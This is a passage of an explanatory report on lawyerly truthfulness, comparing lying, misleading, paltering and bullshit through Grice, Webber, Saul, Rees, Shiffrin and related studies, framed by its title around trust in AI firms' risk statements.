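# Lawyerly Truthfulness and Public Trust in What AI Firms Say About Risk

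## What is lawyerly truthfulness, and how does it differ from lying?

Lawyerly truthfulness is the habit of saying only things that are literally true while letting listeners draw false conclusions or leading them to do so. Moral philosophers have long argued over whether this kind of deception is any better than lying, and psychologists have studied it in negotiations. The question matters in practice when the public depends on a company's own account of a danger, as it does with AI firms, because outsiders often cannot check the facts.

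For example, suppose a company sells an electric heater, and a journalist asks its spokesperson whether people can safely leave it on overnight. She replies, "In all our laboratory tests, not one heater has caught fire." This is true, but she knows that every test lasted two hours and that the company's engineers expect the heater to overheat after about six. She mentions neither fact, and people who read her answer leave the heater on overnight.

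In her reply, she truthfully asserts that no heater caught fire in the tests, but she also implies, without ever saying it, the false claim that the heater is safe at night.

### From a true sentence to a false belief

To assert something is to say it outright and be answerable for its truth. If a heater had burned in the laboratory, the spokesperson would have no excuse. Her message about nights is an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys in context without asserting it. Listeners infer it because they assume that the speaker is being helpful. Grice (1975) coined the word in *Logic and Conversation*. In his example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker implies something less flattering without asserting it, perhaps that the friend might be tempted to steal.

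Grice begins his explanation by observing that conversation is usually a joint effort. People expect one another to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to be "as informative as is required" for their purpose. He compares this last requirement to mending a car together: if you need four screws, you expect your helper to hand you four, not two or six. The cooperation assumption is the listener's assumption that the speaker is giving the information the conversation calls for. It lets the journalist reason as follows.

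1. I asked whether people can safely leave the heater on overnight.
2. She answered with a fact about laboratory tests. Taken alone, that fact doesn't settle my question, since the tests might have been short.
3. She seems willing to help, and a helpful speaker tells me as much as my question requires. If she knew that the tests were too short to settle it, she would say so.
4. She hasn't said so. The tests must therefore cover overnight use, and she must mean that the heater is safe.

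People don't work through these steps one by one; the steps reconstruct why the conclusion is reasonable. The false belief enters at the third step, where the journalist assumes the spokesperson is being helpful when she only appears to be. Grice notes that a speaker who quietly breaks one of these requirements is liable to mislead, and he contrasts her with a speaker who openly opts out by saying that her lips are sealed. If the spokesperson had declined to discuss overnight use, the journalist would have been annoyed but would not have formed a false belief.

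The same thing happens in everyday life. In an example from Berstler's *What's the Good of Language?*, Judith tastes her brother Quentin's cake and finds it disgusting. He asks what she thinks. She cannot bear to tell him, but she cannot bring herself to say "It's delicious!" either, so she says, "This is the best dessert I've had all week." Her only other dessert that week was a badly burned baking experiment. Quentin takes her reply as a compliment, as she knows he will.

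Quentin's sister means him to take her remark as praise, and he does. His mistake is believing her, the same mistake he would have made if she had lied. Berstler also points out that what a remark conveys depends heavily on the setting. If both of them had known about the burned dessert, the same sentence could have been an insult, or a way of saying nothing much. So nobody can identify a misleading statement from its words alone. An engineer who knew that the heater tests ran for two hours would take the spokesperson's reply to mean only what it states, and would conclude nothing about overnight use.

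Berstler adapts another case, from the philosopher Jennifer Saul, in which the stakes are closer to those of the heater than the cake. Frank has a fatal peanut allergy and asks his partner Miranda whether the dessert is safe for him. Miranda, who has cooked it in peanut oil to kill him, answers, "There aren't any peanuts in it." Few people feel that she would have done something noticeably worse by saying "It's safe." Berstler thinks the lie would still be slightly worse, but that murder is so grave we barely notice the difference. Either way, a listener who acts on a false implicature about safety is in as much danger as one who acts on a false assertion.

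A speaker can deceive by lying, which is asserting something they believe is false, or by misleading, which is asserting something true in order to convey, by implicature, something they believe is false. This definition of misleading is narrower than ordinary usage, in which a road sign can mislead and a person can mislead by accident. It covers only deliberate attempts, whether or not they succeed.

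### Careful wording, ambiguity and paltering

Because the definition turns on what the speaker believes and intends, some statements that resemble misleading from the outside fall well clear of it.

Careful wording often misleads nobody. Suppose the spokesperson had said, "In two-hour tests no heater caught fire. We haven't finished the overnight tests, so I can't tell you whether it's safe to sleep with it on." The legal department may have weighed every clause, and an impatient reader may find the answer evasive, but it gives the journalist the fact they need. Hedging is the honest choice when, as Grice describes, a speaker cannot be as informative as the listener wants without claiming something she lacks evidence for.

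Innocent ambiguity produces false beliefs unintentionally. Suppose a company announces that "the 2025 model" switches itself off when it overheats, meaning the design it introduced that year. A shopper who bought an older design in 2025 thinks hers will switch itself off too. She is in real danger, and the company may have been careless, but it did not try to make her believe anything false. In *Lying and Misleading in Context*, Leth (2022) is otherwise hard on misleaders, but likewise exempts a speaker when a hearer, without sufficient justification, reads in a meaning the speaker never intended. But if the company learns of the confusion and decides to leave it alone, it is then letting customers hold a false belief. A firm that does so regularly is practising lawyerly truthfulness, even if it wrote the original sentence in good faith.

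In psychology, paltering is "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression" (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016). *Artful Paltering* gives the example of a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire, and wants a stronger bargaining position. He tells her that more than 100 people sent résumés and that he interviewed the ten with the strongest credentials. Both statements are true, but they lead Claire to infer that he has good alternatives. He would have lied if he had claimed to have three other people to whom he would happily offer the job, and he would have deceived her by omission if she had remarked that he must have plenty of qualified candidates and he had kept quiet. Paltering is active, like lying, but uses only true statements.

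The best-known example from Rogers and colleagues is President Bill Clinton's January 1998 television interview about Monica Lewinsky, in which he said, "There is not a sexual relationship – that is accurate." The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present-tense statement was true, but Rogers and colleagues read it as intended to mislead. They also find that palterers focus on the truth of their words (the assertion), while their targets focus on the false impression those words create (the implicature).

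### When a company asserts something

The definitions so far assume a speaker who can think and talk, and a company can do neither by itself. Philosophers who work on groups have an account of how a group can speak. Townsend, summarising Jennifer Lackey, writes that a group asserts something when a suitably authorised spokesperson, with the right intentions, speaks in virtue of that authority, and that the assertion then belongs to the group itself. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, gives the example of Barack Obama denying through his spokesperson Kevin Lewis that the White House had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. The details are disputed, and Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the standard account. For practical purposes, a company asserts something when it issues an authorised statement that it invites the public to rely on. This includes press releases, published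 safety reports and answers from official spokespeople, but not an engineer's private complaint to a friend. The distinction between asserting and implying is the same for companies as for individuals. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili argues that a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true, and thereby commits itself to.

A company's state of mind is harder to establish. The heater company's spokesperson might never have seen the engineers' findings, in which case she believes both what she says and what it implies. According to a review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups*, Lackey holds that a group can lie when none of its members does, because one party can authorise another to speak, and so to lie, on its behalf. By the same reasoning, a company might mislead through a sincere employee. But a false impression can also arise without anyone planning it, because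 the press office may not know what the engineers know, so the impression alone does not prove that a company meant to mislead.

### Where does lying end?

Philosophers disagree about where the line between lying and misleading falls, and some doubt that it exists. The usual way to draw it is by what the speaker said, as fixed by the meaning of the sentence. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, shows how fine the line can be. A woman who wants people to think she is an orphan lies when she says that her parents went to the top of their high-rise "and jumped off it". If she stops at "and jumped", she has said something true, because her parents did jump, on a trampoline on the roof. Barber suspects that nobody can give a robust account of this boundary, and adopts a working one for the sake of argument.

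Leth goes further and denies that the distinction has any good conceptual, empirical or moral foundation. Leth's conceptual argument begins with features of speech that everybody treats as explicit. When a speaker says "she", the word alone does not settle whom he means, and his words do not settle whether he is serious or joking. Listeners work out both by making assumptions about his intention. If speakers were responsible only for what their words make explicit, any of them could escape a charge of lying by claiming to have meant another woman or to have been joking. So to hold people responsible for anything they say, we must be able to hold them to the assumptions that listeners make with good reason. Leth sees no principle that lets us do this for "she" but not for implicatures.

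On this view, whether a statement counts as a lie should depend on how well warranted the listener's reading was. Leth gives the example of a job interview in which the boss asks a woman with small children how she will manage the long hours. She replies, "I have a mother," but her mother never helps with the children. The woman regarded her answer as a lie, and Leth agrees.

Surveys of ordinary speakers do not settle the dispute. Leth cites one study in which participants mostly declined to call false implicatures lies, and another in which they counted most of the deceptive implicatures as lies. Leth thinks such results could not settle it anyway, because they show how people use the word "lie" but not whether they have good reasons to use it that way. Leth also suspects that the distinction is popular partly because it is convenient for people who want to deceive without lying, but concedes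 that a suspicious origin does not refute an idea.

Viebahn (2021), in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, keeps the distinction between lying and misleading but draws the line in a different place. A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health the day before, but knows that he has since been killed. "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would only mislead. Viebahn attributes the difference to commitment, which makes a speaker responsible for defending that she knows her claim to be true. The test is to imagine a listener asking, "Do you really know he is fine?" After the first answer, the doctor has to defend the claim or take it back. After the second, she can reply that she never claimed he was fine. Viebahn admits that this reply may sound pedantic or disingenuous, but it is consistent with what she said.

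On this test, some falsehoods that a speaker never states outright count as lies. A gardener whose tomato crop failed lies if she says she has tomatoes coming out of her ears, even though nobody takes the sentence literally. A man who knows that John has no car lies if he asks "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?", because the question presupposes the false claim and he cannot later disown it. The heater spokesperson misleads without lying, because if challenged about overnight safety she can answer that she spoke only about the tests. An advertisement that asked "Did you know that our heater is safe to leave on all night?" would be a lie.

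The rest of this report uses lying and misleading as defined above, with assertion as the dividing line. A familiar idiom such as the gardener's counts as an assertion, while questions like the one about the Mercedes remain borderline. This distinction gives both sides the same two things to compare without assuming that misleading is the lesser wrong, which Leth and others deny. Lawyerly truthfulness is broader than misleading because it is a habit and includes leaving false conclusions uncorrected.

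Webber (2013) argues in *Liar!* that lying is morally worse than misleading because a liar damages people's reliance on everything he communicates, while a misleader damages only their reliance on what he implies. Does that defence hold for a company that never lies but habitually misleads?

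## Why does Jonathan Webber think lying damages trust more than misleading?

Most comparisons of lying and misleading ask which does more harm to the person on the receiving end. Webber asks what each does to the deceiver's future usefulness as a source of information. People live by telling one another things, so every community needs members whom others can believe, and it loses something whenever one of them turns out to be unreliable. From there Webber reasons to a difference between the two kinds of deception:

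1. People need to rely on one another for information, so a community needs credible informants.
2. Credibility has two parts. Credibility in assertion is how far listeners can rely on what a speaker says outright. Credibility in implicature is how far they can rely on what she implies.
3. Credibility in implicature rests on the cooperation assumption, since without it listeners would draw no conclusions beyond a speaker's words.
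4. The cooperation assumption already includes truthful assertion. Nobody can be helping a listener to the facts while telling him things she believes to be false.
5. So when listeners catch a speaker lying, both parts of her credibility suffer. When they catch her misleading, only her credibility in implicature suffers.
6. Listeners can still use a known misleader as an informant if they are careful, but they cannot use a known liar at all.
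7. A community therefore has good reason to condemn lying more strongly than misleading, and anyone who is going to deceive has good reason to do it by misleading.

### Why the damage runs one way

The argument depends on the fourth step, that trust in what a speaker implies requires trust in what she asserts, but not the other way round. Suppose the journalist finds out that the heater company tested its heaters for only two hours before its spokesperson said that none had caught fire in the laboratory. She now has good reason to distrust whatever the spokesperson implies, and next time she will conclude nothing about overnight use from an answer about tests. But what the spokesperson said was true, so the journalist can go back and ask, "Has any heater run for eight hours without overheating?" and still have some reason to trust the answer.

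Now suppose she finds out that three heaters did catch fire. She can no longer believe the spokesperson's figures or draw conclusions from them. Asking a more direct question doesn't help, because the spokesperson may answer falsely again.

*Honesty Distinguishes Lying From Misleading* (Webber 2015), an unpublished conference paper, gives Webber's own example of the direct question. Someone asks whether you know who smashed a window. You do, but you answer truthfully, "I was not there at the time." The questioner will naturally conclude that you don't know, since "yes" would have been a more informative answer. A suspicious questioner can then ask, "But do you know who did it?" You now have to tell the truth, lie, or refuse so conspicuously that you reveal that you know. A listener who can't tell which fact is missing can ask whether, to the best of the speaker's knowledge, there are other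 relevant facts, a catch-all question Webber borrows from the philosopher Jonathan Adler.

Webber claims only that a lie damages trust more than a misleading statement that is alike in every other way. He thinks a lie about something trivial shouldn't make people doubt the speaker on important matters, a pattern of lies may do more harm than a first offence, and remorse or a long run of better behaviour can repair the damage.

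### Michael Howard and the boy who cried wolf

Webber's main example is a British television interview with Michael Howard, who had recently left office as Home Secretary. Within two minutes, the journalist Jeremy Paxman asked him twelve times, "Did you threaten to overrule him?" The question needed only a yes or a no, but Howard gave neither.

An evasive answer to a question like this normally implies that the answer isn't yes, because a cooperative speaker would say yes if it were. Paxman stopped the evasion from working by repeating the question. Viewers could see that Howard wanted them to conclude that the answer wasn't yes, but that he would not say no. On Webber's reading, Howard let them see that he had tried to mislead them rather than risk being caught in a lie. Someone comfortable with lying could have said "no" the first time and ended the matter. So although the interview damaged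 Howard's credibility in implicature, Webber thinks it arguably raised his credibility in assertion.

The "arguably" is needed because Howard was on camera, answering a question about a threat that its supposed target could confirm or deny. Someone afraid of exposure would behave the same way in that position as someone who objects to lying, so the interview is weaker evidence of what Howard would have said if nobody could have contradicted him.

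The other illustration is the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The shepherd boy raises false alarms for fun until nobody believes him, and then a real wolf comes for his sheep. Webber imagines that the boy had only implied there were wolves about. Suppose he had told the villagers, truthfully, that the sheep were restless and the dog wouldn't stop barking. After a few wasted trips they would have learned to ignore his hints, but they would never have heard him say anything false. When he finally said outright that a wolf was among the sheep, they would have had some reason to come. Webber claims only that the boy would have had a better chance.

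The fable gives the boy a selfish reason to mislead rather than lie, because he needs people to believe him. Webber adds that a deceiver who plans to keep deceiving has the same reason. People who catch her misleading them may still believe what she says outright, so she can lie to them later. A known liar can no longer deceive them by either lying or misleading. This point is awkward for a defender of honesty, because it means that a misleader values being believed partly because it lets her lie in the future.

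### Where bullshit fits

Webber extends his ranking to a third kind of deception, bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in his essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and he hides this. Storytellers and comedians also disregard the truth, but they do so openly. Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies, because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to conceal it.

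Webber disagrees, and his reason is again about credibility. He first narrows the idea of bullshit. A bullshitter who says something he believes to be false is lying, whatever his general attitude to truth. Bullshitters are distinctive in being willing to assert things they neither believe nor disbelieve. Suppose the journalist asks how the company's heaters compare with its competitors', and the spokesperson, who has no idea, says, "They're the safest on the market." She hasn't lied, because she doesn't believe the claim is false, but she doesn't believe it's true either.

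Webber places bullshitting between misleading and lying by splitting credibility in assertion into two assumptions that listeners make about a speaker. The first is that she asserts only what she believes to be true, and the second is that she never asserts what she believes to be false. Bullshit breaks only the first assumption, and a lie breaks both. Misleading, bullshitting and lying all break the cooperation assumption, so all three damage credibility in implicature.

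| Kind of deception | What listeners can still assume once they know of it | How they can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | She asserts only what she believes | Ask directly about what she implied |
| Bullshit assertion | She doesn't assert what she believes to be false | Ask whether she really believes what she said |
| Lying | Nothing about her assertions | No question to her will help |

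A challenge to a bullshitter has to be about what she believes. If the journalist asks "Is that true?", the spokesperson can reply with more bullshit, but answering yes to "Do you actually believe that?" would make her a liar, which she has the same reason to avoid as Howard had. Webber remarks that saying "Bullshit!" is the simplest, though least polite, way to put the question.

Webber therefore advises being honest or, failing that, misleading before bullshitting, and lying only as a last resort. But the credibility that a bullshitter keeps is of little use to a listener. If a spokesperson says that the heaters are the safest on the market, and the journalist knows only that the spokesperson doesn't believe this to be false, the journalist has learned almost nothing about the heaters. Bullshit therefore seems much closer to lying than to misleading.

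People can also bullshit by implicature. A speaker who has no idea whether a product is safe can assert only truths about it and let listeners conclude that it is safe. Webber thinks this might be a wise strategy for politicians and advertisers, and he ranks it with misleading because it damages only the speaker's credibility in implicature. It isn't misleading as defined here, because the speaker has no belief either way about what she implies.

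### What Webber does not claim

Webber does not say that every lie is worse than every misleading statement. In his example, medical advice that the adviser made up without caring whether it's right is worse than a lie told to keep a surprise party secret, even though the ranking treats lies as the worst. Damage to credibility is only one reason to condemn a deception. Its consequences also matter, as does whether it is cruel, disloyal or a breach of professional duty.

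Webber also restricts his claim to the attitude we ought to have toward lying. In an interview with the podcast *Philosophy Bites*, he began to say that lying is worse than misleading, then corrected himself and said we ought to have the attitude that it is worse. In *On Jonathan Webber’s Discussion on Deception With Words*, a blogger at Ordinary Philosophy objected that since lies and misleading statements serve the same purpose, ranking them is like saying that murder with a hammer is worse than murder with an axe. Webber replied in the comments, "I didn't mean to imply that I think lying is generally worse than misleading." He meant that whenever someone intentionally leads a hearer to a false belief, we ought to have the attitude that it would be worse to do it by lying than by misleading, because we need to preserve everyone's credibility and this attitude is an important part of doing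 so.

The difference is a fine one, because Webber also says that if we ought to have the attitude, then we ought to believe and say that lying is worse. But he denies that the facts about credibility prove this directly. Similarly, a driving instructor has good reason to teach her pupils to treat running a red light as a serious matter, because road safety depends on drivers having that attitude. She doesn't need to show that a driver who runs a red light at an empty junction at three in the morning has harmed anybody.

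In the conference paper, Webber therefore places himself in the tradition of virtue ethics, which starts from the character a good person should have rather than from rules or the outcomes of single acts. On his account, an honest person holds this attitude firmly enough for it to shape her quick, unreflective judgements. If she held it weakly, irrelevant details of the situation would sway her. He also limits the attitude to cases without special considerations. A witness who has sworn to tell the whole truth, for example, may be in a different position.

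### Do listeners keep the two kinds of trust apart?

According to the fifth step of the argument, people who discover that someone has misled them should still believe what she explicitly asserts. Several critics doubt that people do this, or that they should.

Huete Rodríguez (2023), in *You shall not lie nor mislead (unless it is a need)*, a master's thesis surveying the debate, objects that Webber seems to be following his own intuitions on this point. People may instead judge a known misleader dishonest and stop believing her altogether. The blogger at Ordinary Philosophy goes further, suggesting that misleading can damage credibility more than lying because it is harder for listeners to spot and check, and it gives the speaker a way to escape responsibility.

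Webber can answer part of this. In *Liar!* he mostly writes about what listeners have reason to believe, and their actual reactions might be less discriminating. If a speaker misleads while taking care to keep every sentence true, that is some evidence that she cares about not saying false things. But it is also evidence that she is willing to deceive, and she may avoid lying only because a false statement is easier to prove against her. The better explanation depends on the speaker and the consequences she would have faced for lying. So a discovered misleading statement plausibly does less harm to credibility in assertion than a discovered lie usually would, but it's too strong to say that it does none.

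To test how people react, Hall and Mazzarella (2023), in *Pragmatic inference, levels of meaning and speaker accountability*, had each participant read a story in which two colleagues gave the same wrong information in different ways. In one story, the participant manages an advertising agency and needs to know whether there is time to hold a focus group before a deadline. One assistant writes, "You have enough time to organize a focus group," and another writes only, "A focus group is a good idea." The deadline turns out to be the next morning. The participant, who is new in town and needs a kindergarten, then has to choose which of the two to ask for advice.

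Of the 38 participants who compared an outright statement with a hint, 74 per cent chose the person who had hinted. The figure counts only participants who agreed that the hint was meant to convey the false information, so they weren't simply giving the hinter the benefit of the doubt. This fits Webber's view that an explicit falsehood damages trust in a speaker more than a misleading hint does. But the stories didn't specify whether the colleagues had deceived anyone or had just made a mistake.

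In a second study Hall and Mazzarella gave the informants a motive to deceive, and the results were mixed. The participant wanted to know whether an employee called Marie had prepared for a promotion interview, and the informants were assistants who secretly wanted someone else to get the job. Of 39 people choosing between an assistant who had written "Marie is ready" and one who had written "You should interview Marie first," 31 chose the one who had hinted. In other stories the explicit message was a complete sentence that readers naturally fill out, as when "they got married and had children" suggests that the wedding came first. There the preference disappeared, with 28 of 52 choosing the assistant who had hinted. The study did not compare a hint with a fully spelled-out lie.

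Contrary to what Hall and Mazzarella expected, participants trusted an assistant who had written the full falsehood, "Marie is ready for the interview," more than one who had written only "Marie is ready," by 31 to 8. Hall and Mazzarella tentatively suggest that the shorter version looked like an attempt to keep a way out. If so, a deceiver who seems to be preparing an excuse can lose more trust than one who lies plainly, which is close to the blogger's complaint.

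The experiments support Webber's ranking better than his explanation for it. Participants had to pick one of two people who had both been wrong, so choosing the one who had only hinted didn't mean they trusted him. Nobody asked them whether they would believe his next outright statement, as Webber's argument predicts they would.

### Older defences: shared blame and ceded control

Others argued before Webber that misleading is less wrong than lying, but he thinks they gave the wrong reasons. He has two objections to a traditional argument, often traced to Kant. According to that argument, the misled person is partly responsible for her false belief because she drew the conclusion herself.

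The first comes from Adler's 1997 paper *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating*. Conversation only works if its participants assume cooperation, so listeners are obliged to assume it and have no real choice about whether to infer what a speaker implies. The journalist who concluded that the heater was safe at night did what any reasonable listener has to do.

His other reason comes from Jennifer Saul, who argues that even when a victim bears some responsibility, she is wronged no less. Huete Rodríguez quotes her example of two men who have their wallets stolen by muggers. One always keeps to safe streets in daylight, while the other wanders through dangerous areas late at night with money hanging out of his pocket. The careless man bears some responsibility for the mugging, but his mugger is no less guilty.

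Adler still thought lying was worse than misleading. He argued that because people sometimes have a legitimate need to deceive, for instance to protect their privacy or to be tactful, conversation has a norm that demands more truthfulness in what we assert than in what we imply. His evidence was that listeners may appropriately ask "How do you know?" about an assertion, but not about something merely implied. Pepp disputes this evidence in *Assertion, Lying, and Untruthfully Implicating*. If someone says that John and Jane got married and had a baby, it's fair to ask, "How do you know it happened in that order?" The speaker may reply that he never said so, but he would be dodging the question.

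In 2010, Alan Strudler came closer to Webber's view by arguing that a listener hands over more control when she trusts an assertion than when she trusts an implicature. In Pepp's adaptation of his example, a man looking at a house tells the seller that this would be a great neighbourhood for his kids, which implies that his family will live there. The seller can ask, "So you intend to move into this house with your family?" without awkwardness. If he had said outright that he intended to move in with his family, replying "Really, you do?" would have questioned his honesty. Since the seller gives up more options by trusting the assertion, Strudler concluded that lying betrays more trust than misleading does.

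Webber agrees that doubting an assertion is more destructive than doubting an implicature, but he complains that Strudler never explains why. If listeners are obliged to accept implicatures too, doubting an implicature should be just as insulting. Webber draws his explanation from the fourth step of his own argument. If we doubt what someone says outright, we doubt everything she communicates, but if we doubt only what she implies, we can still trust her assertions. He adds that he therefore doesn't need to show that lies harm their victims more than misleading statements do, because a lie does more damage to the speaker's credibility as an informant, which is enough to justify condemning it more harshly.

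Pepp objects that conversations don't reliably go as Strudler describes. If the man has plainly been presenting the house as a home for his children, the seller's question about his intentions will sound distrustful, and "Really, you do?" can be a friendly expression of surprise. This counts against any argument based on how doubts feel in conversation. It does less harm to Webber's argument, which is based on what people learn when they catch a deceiver.

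### Saul and Rees

Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that, other things being equal, misleading is no better than lying, and that outside a few special settings someone who feels the need to deceive "might as well just go ahead and lie". As Webber summarises her reasons, the two need not differ in the deceiver's intention, in the outcome, or even much in the means, since both use the ordinary rules of conversation to produce a false belief. Saul relies partly on cases like the peanut allergy one.

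She also tries to explain why so many people feel otherwise. The Times Higher Education review of her book *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said* mentions the tempting thought that the misled person takes part in her own deception. Huete Rodríguez sets out another part of the explanation, which concerns character. Someone who chooses to mislead because she believes it is less wrong shows an admirable wish to limit the harm she does, and we mistakenly credit the act with the merit of her motive. But people also choose to mislead so that they can deny it afterwards, which is not admirable.

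Webber replies that lying "is the very last thing you should do", because a lie and a misleading statement can damage the speaker's credibility to very different degrees even when the intention and the resulting false belief are the same. This reply works for deceptions that are discovered. If neither the lie nor the matching misleading statement is discovered, neither speaker loses credibility, so the difference Webber points to disappears. So it matters that he is defending an attitude. Pepp notes that someone who judges acts only by their outcomes could agree with Saul about every matched pair and still recommend misleading over lying as a rule of thumb. Such a person would follow Webber's advice while accepting Saul's theory.

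Saul and Webber also disagree about deceptions that people have good reason to commit. Saul thinks that when a legitimate need excuses a deception, we should judge the need and not the method, just as we don't much care how someone struck a blow in self-defence. Webber answers that this would require everyone to agree on which circumstances justify deception. Without that agreement, a community can still press deceivers to do less damage by reproaching lies more than misleading statements.

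Clea Rees reverses the usual ranking, arguing in *Better lie!* (2014) that misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits a greater trust. A liar needs us only to understand and accept what he says, while a misleader needs us to infer a further meaning by assuming that she is cooperating with us. Rees thinks we are morally obliged to make that assumption, and that the misleader exploits our willingness to meet this obligation.

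Berstler bases the distinction between lying and misleading on fairness and doubts that one speaker's lost credibility matters much to a large community, but she sides with Webber against Rees. She points out that the victim of a lie also relies on the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. He may not need it to understand the words, but he needs it to believe them, because he thinks he and the speaker share a goal that requires the speaker to tell the truth. Liars and misleaders therefore both exploit this assumption. Pepp also concludes that both betray the same trust in ordinary conversation. This objection fits Webber's view that cooperation includes truthfulness, and it leaves Rees little basis for saying that misleaders exploit more than liars do.

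Rees makes an exception to her view, Pepp reports, allowing that lying is generally worse than misleading in settings where everyone expects the parties to deceive if it suits them but not to lie, such as courts, business negotiations and adversarial interviews. Howard's conversation with Paxman was an adversarial interview, so Rees can accept everything Webber says about it and still think that lying is better than misleading between friends or colleagues. The boy who cried wolf is the more useful of Webber's two examples against her, because he was talking to neighbours who trusted him.

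Rees's most direct criticism of Webber is that asking a follow-up question helps only a listener who already suspects something and can challenge the speaker, and most victims of a successful deception suspect nothing. Webber accepts that this would defeat the argument that misleading is better because it leaves each victim a way to the truth, but he replies that he never made that argument. His point is that people in general need to protect one another's credibility, and that they can do so only if they hold the attitude that lying is worse. This reply defends the attitude, but it doesn't help the listener Rees has in mind, who never asks the question, or has nobody to ask, and goes on believing something false.

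## Does lying wear down the shared practice of assertion?

Webber's argument is about how a deception affects one speaker's credibility. People who condemn lying often have a broader harm in mind, which is damage to the general practice of taking one another at our word. That thought conflates three claims that need different kinds of support. Suppose the heater company's spokesperson had lied outright and told the journalist that engineers had run the heaters overnight without trouble.

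- A lie lowers the liar's own credibility. If the journalist finds out, she stops believing this spokesperson.
- A lie weakens trust in everyone's word. The journalist and her readers begin to doubt the makers of kettles and toasters too, including those who have never lied.
- A lie breaches the practice of assertion, and is wrong for that reason even if it weakens nothing. The spokesperson relies on a rule that other people keep and she breaks, whether or not anybody finds out.

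Webber defends only the claim that lying damages the liar's own credibility. That claim and the claim that lying weakens trust in everyone's word are predictions about what people will believe, so evidence could refute either. The claim about a breach is a moral one. Evidence that people trust one another as much as they ever did would refute the prediction about everyone's word but not the moral claim.

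### If everyone lied

The idea that a liar injures everybody is old. Barber traces it through the medieval Islamic scholar Ibn al-Qayyim, who compared a lying tongue to a faculty that has stopped working, and Montaigne, who wrote that only our word ties us to one another. Kant taught in his lectures on ethics that a liar destroys the fellowship among people. He held that if I lie to someone who has lied to me, I do him no wrong, but I violate "the right of mankind".

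The argument that people usually draw from Kant is that a liar depends on other people being honest. A lie works only if the listener believes it, and listeners believe assertions because people mostly assert what they believe. If everyone lied whenever it suited them, listeners would have no reason to believe anybody, so nobody could inform others by asserting things or lie to them successfully.

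This describes an imaginary world in which everybody lies. It doesn't follow that each actual lie does a small part of the same damage. A bank would fail if all its customers withdrew their savings on the same morning, but it can meet a steady trickle of withdrawals indefinitely. Many people nonetheless suppose that each lie does some of the damage, and Berstler describes this as a view commonly credited to Kant, on which even one lie harms everyone else's ability to assert.

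Berstler has two objections to this argument. First, people lie to one another all the time, yet assertion as a practice "seems to be doing just fine". Second, if lying degrades the practice of assertion, misleading should degrade the practice of implicature in the same way, so the argument gives no reason to think lying is worse than misleading.

Her point about survival works well against the prediction that lies will destroy assertion, but less well against the milder prediction that they make it less useful, since a practice can survive in poor condition. Huete Rodríguez also cites research showing that most people are bad at detecting lies and that many lies are white lies. If listeners never notice most of the lies they hear, the health of assertion is evidence that unnoticed lies do little damage to trust, but much weaker evidence about what lies do once people discover them.

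Webber's point that distrust of assertions spreads to implicatures, but not the other way round, suggests an answer to her other objection. If that holds for a whole community as well as for one speaker, widespread lying would do more damage than equally widespread misleading, though the damage from misleading would still be serious. In a community where nobody trusted implicatures, anyone who wanted to know whether she could leave a heater on overnight would have to think of every fact an unhelpful seller might leave out and ask about each one.

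### Shiffrin and the liar's reason

Barber notices an awkward consequence of locating the wrong of lying in the harm it does to trust. A skilful liar, whom nobody ever catches, would do less wrong than a clumsy one. Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, avoids this consequence by not relying on measurable harm at all. Seana Shiffrin teaches at UCLA, and she was replying to eight critics of her book *Speech Matters* (2014). One of them, Kate Greasley, had suggested that the book's argument was at best an argument for lying strategically and convincingly. Shiffrin answers that her case never turned on the chances of discovery. Her argument goes roughly like this:

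1. Moral life depends on people being able to trust, with good reason, that what others say represents what they think. Adversaries need this as much as anyone, because without it they may have no way to end a conflict except by force.
2. Everyone therefore has a duty to preserve the conditions for such trust. Shiffrin calls this a mandatory end, an aim that nobody is free to give up.
3. To judge a speaker's reason for speaking, we should ask what would follow if everyone knew that speakers acted on it.
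4. The liar presents as true something she doesn't believe, because it serves her purposes. If speakers openly endorsed that as a reason for speaking, it would be irrational to trust them.
5. The liar therefore acts on a reason that conflicts with an aim she is bound to hold, and that makes her lie wrong.

This resembles the thought about a world in which everyone lies, but Shiffrin uses it to test the liar's reason, not to predict what listeners will do. Suppose the heater company's customers are so loyal that they still believe its spokesperson after a dozen exposed lies. A survey would find no drop in their trust, but they no longer have good grounds for it. Shiffrin says explicitly that lying would still be wrong if the lies were successfully concealed or if listeners doggedly trusted everybody. For the same reason, she condemns what she calls pure lies, which neither deceive anyone nor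 aim to.

She thinks the appearance that our culture can withstand lying is "quickly fading", and she points to failures over climate change and nuclear weapons as signs that people don't trust one another enough to solve large problems together. She calls these passing observations, and her argument doesn't depend on them. They are weak evidence about lying, since governments can believe one another and still fail to agree on carbon emissions.

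In *Speech Matters*, a review of Shiffrin's book, Simpson doubts that lies threaten moral life as deeply as Shiffrin suggests. Her examples include muggers and would-be murderers. Simpson argues that if people can rebuild relations with someone who has attacked them, they can rebuild relations with someone who has tricked them. Most of us are close to people who have sometimes been insincere with us. He suggests a more modest conclusion, that we always have some reason not to lie and that an emergency can outweigh it. This objection weakens the claim that lying endangers the whole of communal life, but it does less to show that the liar's reason for speaking would pass Shiffrin's test.

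Barber asks why Shiffrin's reasoning should apply only to lies. If speakers openly endorsed misleading people whenever it was useful, listeners would be irrational to trust what speakers implied. Barber finds a possible reply in Shiffrin's book, where she argues that moral life needs communication to be precise and to carry authority, and that explicit words supply both. A vague promise is easy to evade, and when powerful people ignore a subordinate's exact words, they can impose their own reading on what the subordinate said.

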